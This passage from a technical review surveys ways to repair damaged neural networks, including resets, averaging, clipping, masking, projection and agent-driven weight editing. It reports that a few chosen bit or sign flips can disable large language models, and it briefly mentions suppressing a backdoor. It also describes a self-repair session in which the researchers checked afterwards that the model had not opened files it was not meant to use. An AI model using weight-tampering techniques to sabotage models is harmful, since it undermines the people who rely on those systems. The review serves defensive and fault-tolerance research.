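A change in entropy may mean only that the weather has changed. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, look for a more direct sign of collapse, which is a network giving the same few answers to everything. They average the logits over a batch, turn the result into probabilities p and calculate the concentration:

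C = Σ_i p_i · ln p_i

With 1,000 classes, C is −6.9 when all classes are equally probable and 0 when one class has a probability of 1. The method resets layers when C rises above its moving average. The further C is above that average, the more layers it resets, starting from the output. Lim and colleagues also add a penalty that pulls important weights back towards values learned under earlier conditions.

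They tested these resets on ETA and on ROID, a method that keeps blending the original weights into the adapting ones.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA, reset every 1,000 updates | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with Lim and colleagues' resets | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID, reset every 1,000 updates | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
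| ROID with Lim and colleagues' resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The gain was largest on CCC-Hard, where the researchers also chose their settings, using 5% of one stream. In an ablation on ROID, the full method reached 21.4% accuracy on CCC-Hard. Accuracy fell to 16.0% when every reset covered all the layers, and to 17.2% when resets came every 20,000 updates. Since that interval is 20 times as long as RDumb's, the ablation doesn't show how much adaptive timing adds to a well-chosen schedule.

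Full resets have a disadvantage when conditions recur. Lim and colleagues repeated four difficult corruptions 20 times. ROID's accuracy rose from 35.3% on the first pass to 38.0% on the last, but with a full reset every 1,000 updates it stayed near 36%, because the resets prevented the network from building on what it had learned in earlier passes. With Lim and colleagues' own resets, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 43.0%.

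Resetting on a fixed schedule can also do harm when corruptions change at irregular intervals. When the length of each corruption varied at random, periodic resets lowered ROID's accuracy on CCC-Hard from 16.5% to 16.0%. They still raised ETA's accuracy from 1.8% to 11.9%, so the harm was limited to a method that was already fairly stable.

The methods described so far adapt to batches of images, and detecting collapse is harder when images arrive one at a time. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting*, Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2026) erase about 10% and then 20% of each image and measure how much the prediction's entropy changes. They expect larger changes when the network is close to collapse, but they don't claim to have proved a causal link. Their method smooths this measure over time and reloads the original weights when the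 smoothed value exceeds seven times its lowest value so far. It also skips updates on the least sensitive 20% of images.

| Vision transformer, one image at a time | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 44.2% | 71.8% |
| Adaptation without resets or skipping | 37.8% | 82.6% |
| Skipping only | 51.0% | 33.0% |
| Resets only | 62.3% | 88.9% |
| Resets and skipping | 62.9% | 89.2% |
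| RDumb | 59.2% | 84.5% |

Resets accounted for nearly all of the improvement in stability. Doloriel and colleagues' method outperformed RDumb, but the advantage can't be attributed to better-timed resets because the two methods also adapt with different losses. Their method took about 2.6 times as long as RDumb on ImageNet-C. They acknowledge that every reset discards useful learning and suggest partial resets as future work.

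### Restoring only the damaged weights

Memory faults and deliberate attacks can flip single bits in a stored weight, and a few flips can disable a language model. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reports that one earlier attack reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 67.3% to zero with three flips. Reloading the whole model repairs temporary faults, but loading a large model from storage can be slow, and the stored copy may also have errors. BitFlipScope therefore tries to find the damage first.

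The program runs the same text through the damaged model and a clean copy, and compares their activations after each block (a group of layers). The activations are nearly identical until the first damaged block, where they diverge sharply. The program then finds the part of the block where the difference is largest, uses short digital fingerprints to identify the altered weight matrix, and compares individual weights only within that matrix. In one example, this reduced the comparisons from about 1.88 billion to 16.8 million. Replacing the damaged matrix restored the original accuracy in every case tested (a recovery fraction of 1).

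The saving is relative to checking every weight individually. An operator who had stored a fingerprint of each matrix could also find the damaged one by comparing fingerprints, without running either model.

Without a clean copy, the program has to infer which block is damaged from the faulty model's behaviour. Each block adds its result F to the activations h that it receives, and the program scales this contribution by a factor α:

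h_next = h + α·F(h)

The program tries values of α from 0.6 to 1.4 in each block and measures the change in the model's loss on questions with known answers. The loss changes little in a healthy block, but in a damaged one it rises sharply when α is above 1 and falls when α is below 1. The program identified the damaged block in all eight single-fault tests, four on each of two Llama models, and 64 questions were enough on the smaller model.

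It can't recover the original weights this way, so it sets α to 0 and the model runs without the block. The table gives accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Before the fault | After one bit flip | Damaged block switched off | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% | 0.80 |

Switching off the block also removes the useful computation it performs, which probably explains the remaining loss of 10 to 13 points. The method works as well as it does because neighbouring blocks in a large language model do similar things. It is less suitable for damage spread over the whole network, such as that caused by quantization.

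### Resetting a robot's pose

In robotics, a reset may move only the robot and leave the network's weights and memory unchanged. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, introduces disturbances while a robot is working, such as moving the target object or blocking the camera. It compares carrying on with three responses: "hold" pauses the robot, "retry" replays actions recorded during an undisturbed attempt, and "reset" returns the robot to its pose before the disturbance.

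| Control network | Success when carrying on | Success with reset | Success with hold | Success with retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 64.6% | 33.0% | 48.9% | 23.8% |
| π0.5 | 73.8% | 74.5% | 92.7% | 49.7% |
| Anchor-Align | 61.6% | 62.5% | 89.7% | 44.8% |
| FastWAM | 70.1% | 69.7% | 94.4% | 49.2% |
| Cosmos Policy | 72.2% | 74.7% | 98.2% | 49.2% |

Resetting the pose made little difference on average for four of the five networks and seriously harmed the fifth. One likely reason for the small effect is that a moved object stays in its new place and the network responds to it as before. Pausing helped the same four networks much more, perhaps because some disturbances were temporary. None of the three responses resets a network's weights or memory, so these results are not evidence about such resets.

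### Averaging outputs over time

Smoothing reduces errors that vary from step to step. Suppose that each output carries independent noise of variance v, and a program applies the exponential moving average with smoothing factor a. The newest output contributes (1−a)²v to the variance of the average, the one before it a²(1−a)²v, and so on. Over a long stream, these contributions add up to

v·(1−a)/(1+a)

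At a = 0.9, the variance after smoothing is about 0.053v, the same as for a plain average of 19 outputs. But smoothing leaves a constant error b unchanged, because the weights in the moving average add up to 1.

Smoothing can therefore make a damaged classifier better or worse. The network's lead on an image is the logit for the right answer minus the highest logit for a wrong one. Suppose the camera films an unchanging scene and the lead varies independently between frames, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. If the average lead is +0.5, the network is right on 69% of frames without smoothing and on 98.5% with a = 0.9. If damage has lowered the average lead to −0.5, the network is right on 31% of frames without smoothing but on only 1.5% with it, because smoothing reduces the random variation that made the lead positive on some frames.

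The errors in consecutive video frames are rarely independent, since the same fog or dirty lens affects them all. If the correlation between the errors is ρ for neighbouring frames, ρ² for frames two apart and so on, the remaining variance is

v · (1−a)/(1+a) · (1+aρ)/(1−aρ)

With a = 0.9 and ρ = 0.9, smoothing leaves about half of the variance instead of a twentieth. As ρ approaches 1, the noise behaves like a constant error and smoothing hardly reduces it.

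Smoothing also delays the response to a real change. After a sudden change, the old value still has a weight of aⁿ in the average n steps later.

| Smoothing factor a | Remaining variance of independent noise | Steps to complete 90% of a sudden change | Delay at 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 4 | 0.1 seconds |
| 0.9 | 5.3% | 22 | 0.7 seconds |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 230 | 7.7 seconds |

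A delay of several seconds may be acceptable when counting fish in a tank, but not when a car has to react to a pedestrian. An operator can shorten the delay by restarting the average whenever the scene changes, if a detector can distinguish scene changes from noise.

### Averaging weights

Averaging in test-time adaptation usually applies to a network's weights rather than its outputs. It cancels errors that point in different directions from one update to the next, but errors that keep pointing the same way still end up in the averaged teacher.

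When a value drifts at a steady rate, its moving average trails it by a/(1−a) steps, so at a = 0.999 the teacher is about 999 updates behind the student. A CCC run lasts about 117,000 updates at 64 images each, so this delay offers little protection. Sójka and colleagues compared averaged teachers with a teacher whose weights never change (a = 1). The student learned either by matching the teacher's predictions or by a contrastive method, which pulls together the activations for two altered copies of the same image and pushes apart those for different images. The table gives the student's accuracy.

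| Training method and teacher | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, twenty passes | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Matching predictions, averaged teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Matching predictions, fixed teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Contrastive, averaged teacher | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Contrastive, fixed teacher | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

The two kinds of teacher did about equally well over one pass, but only the fixed one remained useful over long streams. It kept the original network's weights but re-estimated its normalisation statistics from each batch. Slower averaging only delayed the averaged teacher's decline. In a test of CoTTA with a = 0.9999, the averaged teacher did better than the fixed one over 20 passes but clearly worse over 100.

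Averaging with the original weights instead of the student's recent ones limits drift more reliably. Suppose that every update adds the same error δ to a weight, and the program then keeps a share k of the weight's distance from its original value. The distance settles at

k·δ/(1−k)

With k = 0.99, the accumulated error never exceeds 99 times a single update's error. ROID blends in the original weights in this way, which may explain why it held up much better than ETA on CCC-Hard. The blending also shrinks useful changes by the same proportion, and Lim and colleagues still improved ROID by adding resets.

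### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing averages over altered copies of one input, so it doesn't need a stream of inputs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) added independent Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classified each copy and returned the most common answer. They intended this as a defence against attackers who make small, carefully chosen changes to an image. They also trained their networks with noise, because ordinary networks are often inaccurate on noisy images. Without this training, the vote can lower a network's accuracy.

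The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change to the image smaller than R can alter the winning answer, where

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, with σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.32. The program estimates the probabilities from a finite number of copies, so the certificate can be wrong, with a small probability that the operator sets in advance.

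Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images against every change of size less than 0.5. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so brightening all of them by 0.1 is a change of size 39. A limit of 0.5 allows a uniform change of only 0.0013 per value, about a third of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Fog, blur and visible noise normally exceed this limit many times over, so the certificate for a clean image does not cover its foggy version.

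An operator can also calculate a certificate for the foggy image itself. It guarantees that small further changes won't alter the answer, but the answer may be wrong. Similarly, if damaged weights cause a network to make the same mistake on most of the noisy copies, that mistake wins the vote and may be certified as stable.

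## Dropout masking and clipping

Dropout masking sets some of a network's units to zero while it runs, and clipping limits how large a value can become. Applied in the right place, either can stop one bad value from corrupting the output, but neither restores the correct value.

### Random masks

During training, dropout sets a random share of a network's units to zero at each update so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout continues this random masking after training. It runs the same input many times with a new mask each time, averages the outputs and treats their spread as a measure of uncertainty. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits this method to Gal and Ghahramani (2016).

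A single linear layer shows why averaging over masks doesn't correct a fault. Unit i has activation h_i and weight w_i, and it stays on with probability k. The program divides the surviving activations by k to make up for the missing ones:

y = Σ_i (m_i/k)·w_i·h_i

Here m_i is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The average of m_i/k is 1, so the average of y equals the output without masks. The variance of m_i is k(1−k), so the variance of m_i/k is (1−k)/k. The masks are independent, so the units' variances add up:

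Var(y) = ((1−k)/k)·Σ_i w_i²·h_i²

Suppose ten units each contribute 1 to the output and k is 0.5. The table shows how three faults change the average and spread.

| Fault | Average output | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3.2 |
| One unit contributes 21 | 30 | 21.2 |
| Every contribution doubles | 20 | 6.3 |
| One unit is stuck at zero | 9 | 3.0 |

The one very large contribution clearly increases the spread, but the average settles at 30, the same wrong output the layer gives without masks. When every contribution doubles, the spread grows only in proportion to the output. A unit stuck at zero slightly reduces the spread, so the damaged layer looks more certain than the healthy one.

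In a deep network, the average output over random masks can differ from the unmasked output because later layers are nonlinear. Random masks can therefore change accuracy, but they don't prevent it from collapsing under severe corruption. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) tested MC dropout on CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise. Accuracy was 83.0% at severity 1, 43.9% at severity 3 and 17.2% at severity 5 (chance is 10%). MC dropout was the most accurate of the methods compared at severities 3 and 5. The paper suggests that removing features makes a network more tolerant of noise, though the tolerance may come from training with dropout rather than from the masks applied after training.

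The spread is more useful as a warning, but its size can be misleading. In *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026), a classifier of handwritten digits averaged 100 masked runs per image. It got 99.3% of ordinary test images right, but only 9.7% of noisy ones and 6.8% of unfamiliar ones. Its uncertainty score was 0.33 on ordinary images and 19.19 on unfamiliar ones, but only 0.53 on noisy ones, even though it did no better than guessing on them. A threshold set to flag unfamiliar images could easily miss noisy ones.

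*Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in object detectors. Its method, which randomly skips whole layers instead of single units, performed about as well as MC dropout under distribution shift. On pictures of tattoos, one of the most severe shifts in the test, the Faster R-CNN detector lost about 76% of its accuracy score while the entropy of its predictions rose from 0.80 to 1.57. An operator could use such a rise to trigger another repair or to ask for human help.

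### Masks aimed at a faulty unit

A targeted mask switches off units that the operator suspects are faulty. Suppose a healthy unit would contribute c to an output and a fault adds an error e. Masking the unit removes both c and e, which leaves an error of −c. The mask therefore helps only if e is larger in magnitude than c. If the operator has a clean record of the unit's average contribution, they can insert that average instead of zero. The remaining error is then the difference between the average and the correct value for the current input.

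The same trade-off explains why Karamat and colleagues recovered most, but not all, of the lost accuracy by switching off a damaged block. It also explains why Song and colleagues found that deleting suspicious units could suppress a backdoor but badly reduce accuracy on one class, which those units had evidently also helped the network recognize.

Targeted masks suit faults in a few identifiable units. Fog or noise changes the activations of many healthy units at once, so no small group of units accounts for the whole error.

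### Range restriction

Clipping requires a record of normal values. *FT-ClipAct* (2019) describes the usual procedure for activations. The program runs the healthy network on a small set of validation images and records the largest activation in each layer. It then replaces the activation functions with versions that have an upper limit, sets each limit to that layer's recorded maximum, and fine-tunes the limits. The recorded ranges are a very small clean reference, with one or two numbers per layer.

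Limits on activation functions alone may not be enough, because a fault can grow in the calculations between them. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) therefore proposes Ranger, which also restricts values in selected other layers. Activation functions such as tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, need no measured limit.

The program can cap an out-of-range value at the limit, as Ranger does, or set it to zero. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) compares the two and gives the intuition that eliminating a corrupted value can be better than keeping a finite one in its place. Suppose a layer's normal range is 0 to 6 and a fault turns an activation of 2 into 2,000. Capping gives 6, an error of 4, while zero gives an error of 2. If the correct value was 5, capping is better,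 with an error of 1 instead of 5. In general, zero is closer when the correct value was below half the limit. Setting the value to zero is a form of targeted masking, since the range check determines which unit is masked.

Range restriction works only if the fault pushes a value out of its normal range, and many faults don't. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect of flipping one bit of a number x in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. The format stores a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a fraction that sets the finer value. The last column of the table follows from their formulas.

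| Flipped bit | Effect on x | Would a limit on size catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Becomes −x | No |
| Fraction | Changes by at most half of x | Only if x was close to the limit |
| Exponent, from 1 to 0 | Shrinks towards zero | No |
| Exponent, from 0 to 1 | Grows by a factor of between 2 and 2¹²⁸ | Yes, if the result is out of range |

Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Clipping is very effective against such an error, because even a loose limit removes almost all of it. But a limit on the size of weights can't detect a sign flip, which leaves the size unchanged, though a limit on activations might catch some of the effects later in the network. Some sign flips are disastrous. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) reports that reversing the signs of two carefully chosen weights lowered a 30-billion-parameter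 language model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 78% to zero.

Ko and colleagues' own method keeps more information about the correct value. It divides the possible values into ranges, gives each range a short code and stores check bits for the codes in memory. When the program reads a value, it recalculates the code and uses the check bits to detect whether the value has moved to another range. If so, it substitutes a typical value from the correct range. Unlike ordinary clipping, this also catches values that have shrunk too much.

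The check bits fit into the space that graphics processors already reserve for error correction. In simulations, Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, stayed accurate with up to one flipped bit in a million. Without protection, it collapsed in most runs at one flipped bit in a billion.

### Projecting activations towards clean values

Limits on individual units can't detect an abnormal combination of values that are each normal. Suppose two units always have equal activations on clean inputs, anywhere between 0 and 6. Activations of 5 and 1 are both within range, but the pair never occurs on clean inputs. Projection replaces such a combination with the nearest one that resembles clean data, here 3 and 3. If the right values were 1 and 1, projection removes half of the squared error. The other half remains because that part of the error lies along the line of clean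 values.

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, apply this idea at the input and in the hidden layers. They train an autoencoder for each layer on clean data. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it, so it tends to reproduce familiar activations accurately and to pull unfamiliar ones towards them. While the network runs, the program looks for a correction u to each layer's activations x that keeps the following sum small:

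½·‖f(x + u)‖² + (c/2)·‖u‖²

The term f measures the distance from the clean activations, and c discourages large corrections. If the clean activations lie on a flat surface and the program corrects one layer at a time, the best correction moves x a fraction 1/(1+c) of the way to that surface, which is all the way at c = 0 and halfway at c = 1.

The method needs no examples of the corruption and leaves the network's weights unchanged. Chen, Li and Zhang report better robustness to several kinds of perturbation on three data sets. However, the method must solve an optimisation problem for every input, which slows the network down. It also can't correct an input that a corruption has made look like a clean example of something else, because that input's activations are already close to the surface.

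### A network hardened against radiation

High-energy particles in space can flip bits in computer memory, and one particle may flip several neighbouring bits. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) uses projection to protect small networks against simulated damage of this kind. The networks have 18,000 to 70,000 parameters and predict numbers such as house prices or the remaining life of a jet engine.

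During training, a penalty pushes each row of weights and each layer's activations towards combinations of 32 fixed, wave-like patterns, until these patterns account for about 95% of each row's squared size. A formula generates the patterns, so the program doesn't have to store them in memory that radiation could damage. Training also hides or reverses blocks of weights so that the network learns to tolerate some damage.

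When the network runs, the program checks and repairs each row as follows:

1. It reconstructs the row from the 32 patterns.
2. It scores every weight by the squared difference between its actual and reconstructed values, divided by the square of the largest weight in the row.
3. It flags the row if the highest score is above 0.18 and also more than twice the average score.
4. In a flagged row, it largely removes the weights that score above about 0.35 and reconstructs the row again from the remaining ones.
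5. It replaces the removed weights with their values from the second reconstruction.

The second reconstruction is needed because the first includes the damaged weight and so absorbs part of its error. The program repairs activations the same way, with a slightly lower threshold, which catches some effects of weight errors that the first check missed.

The networks store each weight as an 8-bit whole number from −128 to 127. Flipping bit 7, the sign bit, causes the most damage.

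| Flipped bit | Change in the stored number | Share of damage from single flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1 to 32 | 12.8% |
| 6 | 64 | 31.6% |
| 7 (sign) | 128 | 55.5% |

The check detects most flips of bit 7 but hardly any of bit 6. At Ma and Bloom's settings, the rate at which it flagged damaged rows exceeded the rate for undamaged rows by 77 percentage points for bit 7 and 4 for bit 6. Flips of bit 6 score too low because they change a stored weight by 64, while the largest weight in a row is stored as about 127. The score is therefore at most about (64/127)² = 0.25, which is below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.14 raised the difference for bit 6 to 27 points, but the program then also flagged a quarter of undamaged rows and increased the fault-free network's error by 6.6%.

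Ma and Bloom compared their networks with SECDED, a standard error-correcting code. It adds check bits to each block of memory so that it can correct one flipped bit and detect two. They also tested clipping and RedNet, a method from *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) that trains the network with an activation function whose output grows only slowly. The table gives the extra prediction error relative to an unprotected network over a range of damage levels (lower is better).

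| Protection (median of six tasks) | Up to 1% of weight bits flipped | Up to 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clipping | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RedNet | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| SECDED | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Ma and Bloom's method | 0.76 | 0.72 |

SECDED was clearly better when damage was light, because most blocks had at most one flipped bit. As damage builds up, more blocks have several flipped bits, which SECDED can't correct. With Ma and Bloom's method, the median task tolerated 2.04 times as many flips as it did without protection before the error rose by 5%, compared with 1.62 times for SECDED. For a 50% rise, the figures were 1.96 and 1.07. These results assume that a third of particle strikes flip more than one bit. When only a tenth did, SECDED tolerated more flips before the error rose by 5%.

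Clipping had almost no effect. This is consistent with the 8-bit storage format, which can't hold extremely large numbers, so most faults leave values within or near their normal range. Ma and Bloom also tested a stricter kind of outlier removal, which replaces unusual weights with the median of their row. Its total error was 7% to 87% higher than with projection.

The projection itself accounts for only part of the improvement. Switching it on in a finished network removed 23.4% of the extra error on average. But a fairer comparison is with networks trained from the start only to tolerate damage, with no preparation for projection. The full method had 13.7% less extra error than these networks on average, and no advantage on one of the six tasks.

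The method also roughly doubles computation, or slightly more when the network processes one input at a time, whereas SECDED needs 12.5% more memory. On undamaged networks, it raised the prediction error by a median of 0.3%, but by 11.8% on the worst task. It can't repair a network that wasn't prepared for it beforehand. When Ma and Bloom left out the training penalty on the weights, the repairs raised the error to an average of 1.83 times that of an unprotected network.

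### A language model that repaired a copy of itself

Clipping can also repair a network that has had no special training, if the damage is large and confined to a small area. In a November 2026 experiment described in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues damaged a copy of the language model Qwen3.5-27B, then asked the undamaged model to repair it.

The damage was in layer 30 of the model's 64 layers (numbered 0 to 63). The researchers overwrote eight neighbouring rows of one weight matrix, or 139,264 weights, with random noise that had 200 times the spread of the matrix's normal weights. Each row produces one of the values that this part of the layer adds to the model's activations. In an earlier trial on easy problems, the model scored 69.8% without damage, 70.8% with noise of 20 times the normal spread, 66.7% with 60 times and zero with 200 times.

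The researchers told the model only that a fault had corrupted some values in the copy. The model could run Python code on the copy's weights, inspect its activations and test it on practice problems, but could not train it. The fault didn't affect the model's reasoning because the model itself was undamaged. The tools provided only the damaged copy. The researchers hadn't blocked access to other files, but they reviewed the code and found that the repair session had never opened the original weights.

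The copy's activations grew sharply from layer to layer, and the model first guessed that the fault was in the earliest layers. It clipped every weight beyond five times the median size in its matrix, which made the answers worse. It then compared the largest weight with the median in each output matrix. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The final repair capped weights at 15 times the median in the damaged matrix and, unnecessarily, in 19 others from layers 0 to 10. It changed 0.013% of the weights in these 20 matrices.

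Fan and colleagues tested the copy on 200 new mathematics problems, then applied each part of the repair separately.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 58.5% | – |
| Damaged | 0.0% | 0 |
| Clipping in all 20 matrices | 33.0% | 0.56 |
| Clipping in the damaged matrix only | 55.0% | 0.94 |
| Clipping in the other 19 matrices only | 0.5% | 0.01 |

Clipping only the damaged matrix gave almost complete recovery, but clipping the healthy matrices as well lowered accuracy by 22 points. The full repair changed 158,399 weights, so at least 19,000 of them were undamaged. Healthy language models need some unusually large weights, and a limit that is harmless in one matrix can damage another.

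The repair did not restore the original weights. The clipped rows had almost no correlation with the originals, and their overall size was still about ten times too large, down from more than 200 times. The new limit was about 10 times the matrix's normal spread, well below the 20-times noise that had been harmless in the earlier trial. Clipping therefore worked by reducing the error to a size the rest of the network could tolerate.

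The repair also improved accuracy on other tasks, although the model had tested it only on mathematics. On six sets of questions about images, the copy's average accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, or 83% of the undamaged model's score. On one of these sets, which tests clicking the right element on a screen, accuracy rose from 0% to 89%, compared with 93% for the undamaged model.

Smaller models from the same family failed at the equivalent task, and their damaged copies stayed at 0%. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, because almost all of its code failed to run. The 4-billion-parameter model identified the wrong layer as faulty and added random noise to many matrices. The 9-billion-parameter model also changed weights by trial and error. Its code once printed the spread of every matrix. One spread was about eight times as large as any other, but the model did not act on it.

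These were failures to find the fault, so they don't show that clipping would have failed on the smaller copies. The researchers ran only one repair session for each size, so it's uncertain how reliably the largest model would succeed again. A short program could detect damage this obvious without a language model by comparing the largest and median weights in each matrix, but it would miss a reversed sign or the small errors that quantization spreads over every weight.

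## The five repairs compared on the same damage

A reversed sign is a useful first test of the five repairs because it changes a network's output without changing the size of any weight. The example below has only two weights, so readers can check every result by hand.

### Two faults in a two-weight network

The clean reference computes 2x₁ + x₂, where each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The table gives the mean squared error.

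In case A, a fault changes the weight on x₂ from 1 to −1. The network then computes 2x₁ − x₂, which is wrong by 2 on every input. In case B, the weights are intact but the sensor for x₂ reads 1 too high, giving 0 or 2 instead of −1 or 1, so every output is also 1 too high. The last column shows what happens if someone later fixes the sensor but leaves the repair in place.

| Repair | Case A | Case B | Case B after the sensor is fixed |
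|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reset to the saved weights | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Smoothing over noisy copies | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Masking x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clipping | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distillation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Distillation, x₂ always 0 in the repair data | 4 | – | – |
| Paired distillation, no trainable bias | – | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A reset restores the correct weight in case A, but in case B the weights were never wrong. Smoothing fails in both cases because the added noise averages out, leaving the same wrong output. Masking x₂ always leaves 2x₁, which is wrong by 1, so it reduces an error of 2 but not an error of 1. Averaging many runs with random dropout masks would leave both errors unchanged.

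In case A, clipping limits the weights to between −2 and 2, so it doesn't change a weight of −1. In case B, it limits the sensor reading to between −1 and 1. This corrects a reading of 2 to 1 but doesn't change a reading of 0, which should be −1, so half the outputs are still wrong by 1.

In case A, distillation with a step size of 0.5 halves the weight error at every update. Over three updates, the weight goes from −1 to 0, 0.5 and 0.75, and the mean squared error falls from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0.06. If x₂ is always 0 in the repair data, the weight never changes.

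In case B, the reference receives the correct reading and the student receives the faulty one. A student with a trainable bias (a constant added to the output) learns to subtract 1. Without a bias, its best option is to halve the weight on x₂. Readings of 0 and 2 then contribute 0 and 1 to the output, as they do with clipping. The bias repairs the output perfectly while the sensor is faulty, but it makes every output wrong once the sensor works again.

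Different damage would change the order. If the fault in case A had raised the weight from 1 to 100, clipping would have reduced the error from 9,801 to 1.

### Several repairs for one robot controller

No published study appears to have applied distillation and all four heuristics to the same damaged network. The five repairs can't be ranked by comparing results from separate papers, because the papers use different networks, damage and tests.

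In the closest study, *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), Jia tried several repairs on one compressed robot controller. Jia removed 4 of its 12 layers, then trained the remaining 8 to match the original's activations and predict recorded robot actions. On recorded data, the compressed controller predicted gripper movements with 99.6% of the original's accuracy. But it failed all 72 attempts to put an aubergine in a basket with a simulated robot arm, while the original succeeded in 40.

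The student often grasped the aubergine but never carried it to the basket. In the four attempts that Jia compared step by step, the student commanded less upward movement than the original. Adding a constant to the vertical commands didn't help, whatever its size. Clipping those commands to a minimum value preserved the grasp but produced almost no successes. Another 10,000 updates on the original training data gave 0 successes in 36 attempts.

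The student recovered when Jia replaced half the training data with recordings of the original controller performing the task in the same simulated environment. It then succeeded in 18 of 36 new attempts, compared with 17 for the original. With so few attempts, the true success rates could differ by 20 percentage points in either direction, but the improvement from zero is clear. The recordings included only successful attempts, and the effect of that selection is unknown.

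The failed student was itself trained by distillation, so this is mainly evidence about repair data. As in case A, the same method can succeed or fail depending on which inputs the student sees. Jia's remedies did not include resets, output smoothing or dropout masking.

### Blind repair of vision models

In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (November 2026), Li, Cai and colleagues compared repairs on a wider range of faults, using ones that can occur when a developer moves a vision model to a new system. Some faults changed the incoming images, for example by inverting their brightness or rotating them. Others changed the stored weights, for example by overwriting rows with noise or flipping the kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image. A few changed how another program interprets the outputs, for example by shifting every class label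 by one place.

The researchers asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to find and undo these faults. It worked as an agent, choosing its own tests and writing code to edit the weights. It could read all the weights but could run the vision model at most 50 times, on up to 200 or 500 images each time. It had no clean copy and could not use gradients. After the first round of tests, the researchers also didn't tell it whether the vision model had a fault.

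The study compared the agent with three alternatives. The first was a program that used labelled images to choose the best script or pair of scripts from a library of repairs. The second was entropy minimisation, the method used by Tent. The third was fine-tuning all the weights on 200 or 500 labelled images. The table shows first-round results for ResNet-50, given as the median recovery fraction over three versions of each fault.

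| Fault | Agent | Scripts | Entropy minimisation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour channels reversed | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Eight rows of weights overwritten with noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Image brightness inverted | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Image rotated by 90° | 0.95 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Kernels flipped | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Weights stored in the wrong axis order | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
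| Input channels of a layer shuffled | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.37 | −0.20 |

The library had scripts designed for the first two faults, and the agent added almost nothing on those. The script for noisy rows set unusually large rows to zero, a form of targeted masking. Li and colleagues point out that the language-model repair described earlier dealt with the same kind of fault. A similar script might have worked on that model too, but nobody has tested it.

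Masking was much less effective against shuffled channels in a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image. In two of three runs, the agent found the damaged layer but not the correct order of its channels, so it switched off that branch of the network. The recovery fractions were 0.27 and 0.29. In the third run, it restored the order, and the fraction was 1.04.

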